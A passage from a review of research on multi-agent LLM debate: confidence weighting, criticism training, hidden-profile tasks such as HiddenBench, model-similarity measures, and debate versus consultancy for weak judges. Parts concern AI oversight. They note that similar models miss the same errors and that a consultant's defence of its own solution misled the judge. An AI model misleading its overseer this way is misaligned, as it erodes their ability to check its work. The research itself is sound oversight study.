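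Zhu and colleagues prove that variety can't reduce the chance of a right final answer, provided that the chance never falls as the number of different starting answers rises. The result depends heavily on this assumption, which isn't always reasonable. If six of ten answers were right and the other four were wrong in different ways, selecting for variety would keep only one right answer out of five. A vote on the original ten would have chosen the right answer, but models that merely count answers would now start with 20% of them right instead of 60%. Variety therefore helps most when the right answer is rare, or when the models can recognise it once they see it.

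### Confidence that tracks correctness

In their second change, Zhu and colleagues have each model attach a confidence score from 0 to 10 to its answer, so that the others can give more weight to confident answers. Suppose two models are right with a confidence of 8 and three are wrong with a confidence of 3. Weighted by confidence, the right answer gets 16 of the 25 points, or 64%, instead of two votes out of five. With the confidence levels reversed, it would get 20%.

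Language models are often confident when they are wrong, so Zhu and colleagues train them to judge their own accuracy. Roughly, if a model states its confidence as a probability c, it receives a reward of log c when it is right and log(1 − c) when it is wrong. A model that is right 70% of the time gets the highest average reward by stating 0.7. Each model also receives a reward for right answers given after seeing the others' confidence, which trains it to use that information. Zhu and colleagues report that their methods beat both ordinary exchange and majority voting on six sets of questions.

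This addresses the problem of the diluted expert, because a model with good reason to be sure can keep more of its influence. The other models still learn only that it is confident, not why.

### Training models to criticise

Liu and colleagues extend the counting model with a step in which each debater criticises the arguments it has read and forms its own view of them. This criticism adds counts, and it helps if the right answer's share of the added counts is larger than its share of the debater's current belief.

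For example, suppose the five models that start at 60% also receive criticism that adds one count per round, of which 0.8 goes to the right answer on average. After one round, the expected belief is (3 + 3 + 0.8)/11, or 61.8%. The increase comes entirely from the criticism, since the peers' answers are still neutral. If criticism kept the same advantage over the current belief, five rounds would raise the expected belief to about 65%. Each round adds less than the one before because the models have accumulated more counts.

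Liu and colleagues also point out that models become more alike as they read the same material, which weakens the final vote. Together, these effects would explain why accuracy often rises for a round or two and then falls.

To train this skill, Liu and colleagues have a model solve a maths problem several times, show it two of its own solutions and ask it for a final answer. In one version, one solution reaches the model's most common answer and the other reaches its second most common, and they appear in random order. The researchers reward the model for right answers both before and after the comparison. They report better results from exchange on several sets of maths problems. The training also made the models more accurate on their own, so part of the improvement may come from better first answers.

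### One good argument against several weak ones

A 2025 theorem by Hu and co-authors gives conditions under which exchanging answers beats voting, which seems to contradict the martingale result. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) explains how both results can be true.

Hu and co-authors suppose that a hidden concept, such as the correct interpretation of a question, determines how likely each response is. Given the concept, a model's next response doesn't depend on anything else about the question or the earlier discussion. They also require at least one initial response to fit the true concept better than it fits any other concept. Such a response makes right answers more likely in the next round. Under further technical conditions, the final answer is right more often than the first vote.

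For example, suppose two interpretations, A and B, start out equally likely, and A is right. Four models give answers that are each 1.5 times as likely if B is true. A fifth gives an argument that is 20 times as likely if A is true. A vote goes four to one for B, and the counting model would treat the fifth argument as just one vote. A model that combined the evidence by Bayes's rule would compare 1.5⁴, or about 5, with 20 and give A a probability of 80%.

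The same reasoning can go wrong if the models aren't independent. Suppose each of the four wrong answers is 3 times as likely under the wrong interpretation. If the answers are independent, the odds are 81 to 20 for the wrong interpretation, and the right one gets only 20%. If all four repeat a single mistake, it should count only once, and the right interpretation should get 87%. A model that treated the copies as independent evidence would therefore be about 80% confident in the wrong interpretation. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) uses a similar theory to show how correlated answers can reinforce a shared misconception.

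Yoa and colleagues conclude that models should exchange answers only when doing so is likely to help. In their method, one model answers first and consults others only if it is uncertain. Suppose it consults them on 30% of questions, a helpful response is available in half of those cases, and seeing one raises the chance of a right answer by 20 percentage points. Their theorem then guarantees an overall gain of at least 3 points, provided that consulting the others does no harm when no helpful response is available.

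### Finding the right answer and keeping it

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, divide the problem into two parts. At least one model has to propose the right answer, and the group then has to choose it even if most models proposed something else. In one test, four models answered 300 questions from several academic subjects. The table groups the questions by the models' answers before the exchange.

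| Before the exchange | Questions | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The majority was right | 217 | 211 |
| The right answer was outvoted | 35 | 16 |
| Nobody had the right answer | 48 | 2 |
| Total | 300 | 229 |

The group recovered 16 outvoted answers and found 2 new ones, but lost 6 that a vote would have got right. The net gain was 12 questions, or 4 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues express this as an identity:

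gain over voting = H × R + A × I − C × L

H, the recoverable headroom, is the share of questions on which the right answer is outvoted, and R is the fraction of these that the group recovers. A is the share on which nobody has the right answer, and I is the fraction of these that the group solves. C is the share on which the majority is right, and L is the fraction of these that the group loses.

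To increase the number of right proposals, Zhao and colleagues made hundreds of copies of a model with small random changes to its weights and chose four that were right on different practice questions. One version of their method adds one copy at a time, choosing the copy that solves the most questions that no copy in the group has solved yet. This coverage has diminishing returns, so greedy selection is much safer here than it was for debaters with complementary information.

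Averaged over eight sets of questions, four copies of Qwen3-4B chosen this way scored 77.0%. Four ordinary copies scored 74.8% with exchange, and a vote among 20 independent answers scored 71.6%. But 2.5 points of the gap between ordinary exchange and voting come from 60 questions about morality, and ordinary exchange did much better on these when Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment. Over five repetitions, selecting copies for coverage scored 1.5 points higher than ordinary exchange for Qwen3-4B and 2.0 points higher for a second model, OLMo-3-7B. The 95% confidence interval for the Qwen gain barely excluded zero.

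The second part of the problem is choosing the right proposal. Zhao and colleagues model this by adding counts to each answer for the evidence that supports it. Suppose three models propose a wrong answer and one proposes the right one, so the counts start at 3 and 1, and checking adds four more. If 70% of the added counts go to the right answer, it still loses, 3.8 to 4.2. It needs more than 75% of them to win.

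The system used in the experiments is simpler. The models vote, and if there is a tie, a model examines the tied answers and picks one. Across four groups of Qwen3-4B models and five sets of questions, a vote on the initial answers scored 76.1%, and adding the tie-break raised this to 76.5%. After three rounds of exchange, the same procedure scored 78.5%, so the exchange added about 2 points beyond what voting and tie-breaking achieved on the initial answers.

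The discussion also discarded many right answers. The right answer was present but outvoted on 7.9% of questions at the start and on only 1.1% after five rounds. Most of that drop came from models abandoning right answers, not from those answers winning the vote. The share of questions on which any model had the right answer fell from 84.0% to 79.3%, while the vote's accuracy rose by only 2.1 points. A system that kept the initial proposals and checked them again at the end might recover some of the lost answers.

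To test directly whether models respond to evidence, Zhao and colleagues held the proposed answers fixed and changed the messages from peers. Three messages supporting the right answer raised average accuracy from 32.5% to 65.5%. This mainly shows that models follow their peers, because the experimenters chose which answer the messages supported, and similar messages that didn't name the answer barely changed accuracy. A better test compared sound and faulty reasoning of equal length, with all mention of the answers removed. Sound reasoning made the right answer more probable than faulty reasoning did, for both models and both sets of questions.

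This ability doesn't always lead to better results. On one set of maths problems, all four groups of OLMo-3-7B models had some right answers that were outvoted and could have been recovered, yet every group did slightly worse after exchanging answers than with an immediate vote. Qwen2.5-3B, an older and smaller model, gained almost nothing from the exchange. Exchanging answers may therefore make little difference mainly when the models are weak, but these experiments compare too few models to establish that.

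### Answers that nobody starts with

The models in these experiments all had the same information, so the gains came from correcting random mistakes, not from pooling different knowledge. When information is divided, the right answer may not be among the initial proposals, in which case a vote can't produce it. Similarly, in the geometric model, a judge who picks one output can't obtain a combination of outputs.

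In the ward example, voting finds the right disease 37% of the time. Nobody names that disease in 8 of the 27 equally likely sets of guesses, so even a checker who recognised it whenever someone named it would be right only about 70% of the time. Sharing the test results instead gives the right answer every time.

Averaging beliefs has a similar limit, because an average can't be higher than the highest belief in it. In the XOR example, both debaters' estimates stay at 1/2, so their average does too.

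Enough votes can sometimes reveal information that is divided among the debaters. If each specialist could make thousands of separate guesses, the true disease would receive about 33% of the votes and each of the others about 22%, because the specialist who ruled out a wrong disease would never vote for it. The true disease would win even though no specialist would be more than 33% sure of it. In the XOR example, extra votes would not help.

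Exchanging full responses can also produce an answer that no model began with, since models read one another's reasoning. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues with Qwen3-4B, this happened on 7% to 10% of the questions that every model initially got wrong. Those models all had the same facts, so they could only correct or extend one another's reasoning. Models with different facts would need to include them in their responses, which they can't do if they can exchange only answers and confidence.

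## Experiments in which the evidence is split among models

In experiments, language models that can exchange full messages often fail to share facts that only one of them has, and the group ends up far less accurate than a single copy of the same model that has all the facts. Rules that make the models share their evidence remove most of this loss.

### A task in which nearly everyone starts out wrong

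Psychologists introduced hidden-profile tasks in the 1980s to study how people pool information. Everyone in a group receives the same facts, which favour a wrong option, and each person also receives a private fact. The group can identify the right option only by combining the private facts. The participants don't know which of their facts the others lack.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, adapt this design to language models. In one task, four community leaders have to decide where to evacuate a village. They all know that:

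- West City, across a bridge, has hotels with plenty of supplies.
- East Town, through a tunnel, offers shelter and volunteers.
- North Hill has only a school with little privacy. A mudslide has blocked the walking trails there, though there is also a driveway.

North Hill looks like the worst choice. But each leader also knows one more fact:

- The river is just below the level of the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
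- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire has blocked the supply truck.

The first two private facts rule out West City, because the river is about to flood the bridge. The other two rule out East Town, because the truck and the fire are blocking the tunnel. The villagers can still drive to North Hill, so that is the right answer. The facts are complementary, since knowing that a truck is heading for a tunnel is of little use to someone who doesn't know about the fire.

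Li and colleagues gave three tasks of this kind to 24 groups of four people and to groups of four copies of GPT-4.1. They then built HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 tasks, and used it to test 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. The table shows the percentage of individual participants who chose the right option.

| Participants | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts from the start |
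|---|---|---|---|
| People, 3 tasks | 12.5 | 38.5 | 60.4 |
| GPT-4.1, 3 tasks | 0.8 | 23.3 | 73.3 |
| 15 models, 65 tasks | 8.2 to 21.7 | 30.1 on average | 80.7 on average |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (the best), 65 tasks | 21.7 | 67.1 | 98.1 |

The last column is a practical substitute for the pooled score. On the three tasks, discussion closed about 54% of the gap for people but only 31% for GPT-4.1. On the full benchmark, it closed 59% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

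Accuracy before discussion was low partly because of how the researchers chose the tasks. GPT-4.1 wrote 200 candidate tasks, and the researchers kept the 57 that it usually solved when given all the facts and usually failed when given only some of them. The other eight tasks came from the researchers or from earlier studies of people.

### Why the groups fail

Unlike the debaters who withheld evidence in earlier examples, these models weren't competing and had no judge to persuade, so they had no reason to hide anything. Their instructions limited each message to one or two sentences, but that is enough to state one fact.

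Li and colleagues tested whether the models failed at sharing the facts or at reasoning about them by forcing each model to disclose all its information in its first message. On 18 tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 3.7% to 92.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%. Both models could therefore combine the facts once they had them. The weaker groups tended to agree on the popular option before sharing their private facts, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's messages noted when a fact was new to it and requested others.

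Asking models to disclose their information was less effective than forcing them to. On the three original tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 36.7% when told that members might have different information, and 46.7% when told to share everything. Longer discussions didn't reliably help either. Accuracy rose from 10.8% after five rounds to 23.3% after fifteen, then fell to 13.3% after twenty, although with so few tasks the fall may be due to chance.

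The effect of instructing some members to dissent varied greatly between models. One dissenter in a group of four raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23% to 49%, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89% to 31%. Dissent alone is therefore not a reliable way to bring out private facts.

A short procedure worked much better. For two rounds, each model states one or two relevant facts and gives a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each model then summarises the strongest evidence and votes. On the same 18 tasks, accuracy rose to 80.0% for GPT-4.1 and 72.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the procedure never mentions that members have different information. The gain might be smaller on other tasks, because these 18 were unusually hard for groups without the procedure. Such groups of Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 17.3% on them, compared with 55% on the whole benchmark.

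### Stronger models and larger groups

A model's ability to solve the tasks alone is a poor predictor of how well a group of its copies will do. With all the facts, most of the 15 models were right more than 80% of the time, but the GPT-5 versions did little better in groups than the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini. Discussion made no difference for GPT-5 Nano. These models date from 2025 or earlier, but in a later experiment, DeepSeek-V4-Pro still scored only 43.1% after a discussion in fixed turns, compared with 95.4% with all the facts.

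Larger groups of GPT-4.1 generally did worse. Accuracy after discussion was 51% in groups of three, 32% in groups of four and 2% in groups of seven. However, groups of six did better than groups of five, and groups larger than four were tested on only five tasks per size.

The instructions for generating the tasks require every private fact to be necessary, so some decline is inevitable as groups grow. If each member independently has an 80% chance of mentioning its fact, all the facts come out 51% of the time in a group of three but only 21% in a group of seven. The actual decline was steeper, so members of larger groups may also have been less likely to mention their facts. Either way, adding a debater with essential knowledge raises the pooled score but can make the group less likely to reach it.

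### Controlling the discussion

Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, add a controller that decides what to ask for next and which model should answer. After each message, every model states how probable it thinks each option is. The controller uses these estimates and the transcript to measure uncertainty, disagreement, repetition and new evidence, and to detect agreement that has come too early. In the simplest version, fixed rules then select one of four requests:

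- If the group is confident but has heard little new evidence, a model has to test the leading answer.
- If the models disagree, the one furthest from the group explains its view.
- If the discussion is repetitive, the model that has spoken least provides a new fact.
- Otherwise, the model that has spoken least gives evidence for or against an option.

A further step simulates the alternative requests and replaces the chosen one if its effect falls too far short of the best. This step has a statistical guarantee, but the guarantee covers only the method's own measure of a good discussion, not whether the answer is right.

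In the main result, accuracy on HiddenBench, averaged over 12 models, rose from 26% with fixed turns to 83% with the controller. The fractions suggest that the two figures come from different numbers of tasks, 65 and 45. A comparison without the simulation step seems to use all 65 tasks for both figures, and accuracy rose by nearly the same amount, from 28.5% to 84.3% averaged over 15 models. The simulation step, which provides the guarantee, therefore doesn't seem to be responsible for the gain.

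The controlled groups also beat copies that had all the facts from the start but didn't discuss them. Those copies averaged 73.1%. Combining the facts in stages probably helps weaker models, which may overlook something when they read everything at once. The smaller Qwen models improved the most over the copies that had all the facts. Qwen3-4B, for instance, scored 36.9% with all the facts and no discussion, and 82.6% with the controller.

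It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the controller's decisions. Consilience tells each model which facts are visible only to it and instructs it to say when a fact rules out an option. HiddenBench's standard instructions do neither. If the fixed-turn discussions used the standard instructions, better instructions may explain part of the gain. Removing any one of the controller's four requests made little difference on average. The largest drop, from 88.1% to 83.5%, came from no longer asking the model that had spoken least for evidence.

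In a test with Qwen3-8B, Babu and colleagues held the request fixed and changed only which model answered it. Their method of choosing the speaker produced slightly more immediate improvement than simple rotation, but rotation came slightly closer to the best available speaker. Always choosing the model that had already spoken most was much worse. For groups like these, making sure that every model speaks is probably more important than finding the ideal order.

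### How similar models' mistakes are

In Young's geometric model, what debaters gain by combining their knowledge depends on how their knowledge differs. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure a related kind of difference, which is how often two models give the same answer beyond what their accuracy would predict. Their measure, CAPA, is

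(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, both would be right 49% of the time and both would choose the same wrong option 3% of the time, so the expected agreement is 52%. If they actually agree on 76% of the questions, CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.5. A value of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would, and 1 is the maximum. The full version uses the probabilities the models give to each option, not just their final choices.

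Goel and colleagues asked nine models to judge the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be right, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was less accurate than Llama-3.1-70B, scoring 41% against 51%. A judge in a debate could also favour the debater that shares its misconceptions.

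They also trained stronger models on the answers of weaker ones. The stronger models improved more when the two made different mistakes, which suggests that the stronger models were learning something they lacked. But more capable models tended to make more similar mistakes. If this continues, using several leading models to check one another will provide less protection than you would expect from their number, because they may all miss the same errors.

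These results support Young's general idea that similarity matters, but they don't test his formula. CAPA compares answers, while principal angles compare the directions that models can represent. The private information value, η, also depends on the judge's standard. In a hidden-profile task with three options, for example, two models that always choose the same wrong option have a CAPA of 1, the highest possible value, even though each may hold the fact that the other needs.

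### Debaters who share what the judge lacks

Experiments with a judge usually give both debaters the same information, so they show whether debate can close the gap between the debaters and the judge, but not how much the debaters gain from differences between the two of them.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) describe earlier experiments comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer. In several of these, including a 2024 study by Khan and co-authors, debaters argued about a text that the judge couldn't see, and debate could beat consultancy. The advantage shrank when the judge could read the text, so some of it probably came from the debaters finding and quoting the relevant passages. Also in 2024, Kenton and co-authors extended the comparison to mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge could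 see the whole problem, and found smaller gains.

Elasky and colleagues study the harder case, in which nothing is hidden. A strong model writes a solution to a problem, and a second copy of the same model, the critic, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is right. In consultancy, the first model defends its solution without a critic.

The experiments measure the judge's performance with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. In one case, the judge under consultancy accepted every solution. It was right 60.8% of the time, because 60.8% of the solutions were correct, but its macro-F1 was only 0.378.

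The June update of *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) adds mathematics problems to the original code and logic problems. The table gives the judge's macro-F1 in each format.

| Task | Debaters / judge | Full debate | Solution and first criticism | Consultancy | Solution only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.906 | 0.896 | 0.766 | 0.719 |
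| Logic | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.773 | 0.761 | 0.615 | 0.621 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.690 | 0.709 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.746 | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.833 | 0.846 | 0.692 | 0.661 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.777 | 0.789 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.739 | 0.752 | 0.741 | 0.729 |

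Nearly all the benefit comes from the critic's first message. Adding the later speeches raised the score in four of the eight rows and lowered it in the rest. Debate clearly beat both consultancy and showing the judge the solution alone in only four rows. In mathematics with the gpt-oss models, debate beat consultancy, but the judge did just as well with the solution alone. Consultancy is a weak comparison there because the model's defence of its own solution misled the judge.

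### When a criticism helps

One programming problem asked for a tree with n nodes whose branch sizes, counted in a particular way, add up to s. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, but the proposed program rejected a request only if s was less than n. Without a critic, the judge tested the supplied examples and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge checked the case where n and s are both 3. The program did not reject this request, even though the minimum total is 5. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a criticism is most useful when it turns a difficult overall judgment into a small claim that the judge can check.

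This works only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and if the judge checks the critic's claims. In another problem, the critic correctly reported that a program failed when n was 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, rejected the criticism on the mistaken grounds that the program handled that case separately. This judge had done its own checking in 82% of its correct code verdicts under consultancy, but in 31% with a critic.

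Even the successful judges may rely heavily on the critic. Judges did much worse when the critic was wrong, and the June update suggests that they often just adopt the critic's view. But the problems the critic got wrong were probably also harder, so the comparison can't show whether this is true.

The setup also differs from the 2018 game because the critic may agree with the solution. A commenter on the post objected that this resembles a grader with extra help more than adversarial debate, and the researchers agreed that it isn't adversarial. They don't claim that later speeches are useless in training, where Kenton and colleagues found that a reply to the critic helped a weakened judge.

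### Human and AI judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compares human judges with AI judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, one arguing for a true statement about a little-known scientific or technological development and the other for a false one. Neither copy had any private documents. They spoke simultaneously for three turns of up to 100 words each, and the judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate.

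People's accuracy rose from 41.3% (38 of 92 people) to 57.6% (53 of 92) with debate, while it fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. The rise with debate was statistically significant, but the final accuracy was modest. If 92 people tossed coins to choose their answers, at least 53 would be right about 9% of the time. The study deliberately included many people with mistaken beliefs about the topic, so the debate group started below chance. Some of its improvement may therefore have come from people becoming unsure rather than recognising the truth.

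Results for AI judges varied widely. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a change just short of statistical significance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the instructions gave the judges a general belief about the topic, which was right in half the cases and wrong in the rest, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50.3% to 60.1%. The paper's title is therefore too broad. The comparison with people is also uneven, because most of the AI judges already knew most of the answers when they weren't given such a belief.

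Carro and colleagues also tried panels of judges. A vote among people, weighted by their confidence, was right 65.3% of the time after the debate, up from 45.8% before it. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further. For AI judges, the effect of discussion depended on the panel's make-up. Accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1% for panels of seven copies of one model, which could be chance. It rose from 58.3% to 64.3% for panels of different models with different personas.

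In the panels of identical models, a judge in the minority was more likely to give up a right answer than a wrong one. The opposite was true in the mixed panels.
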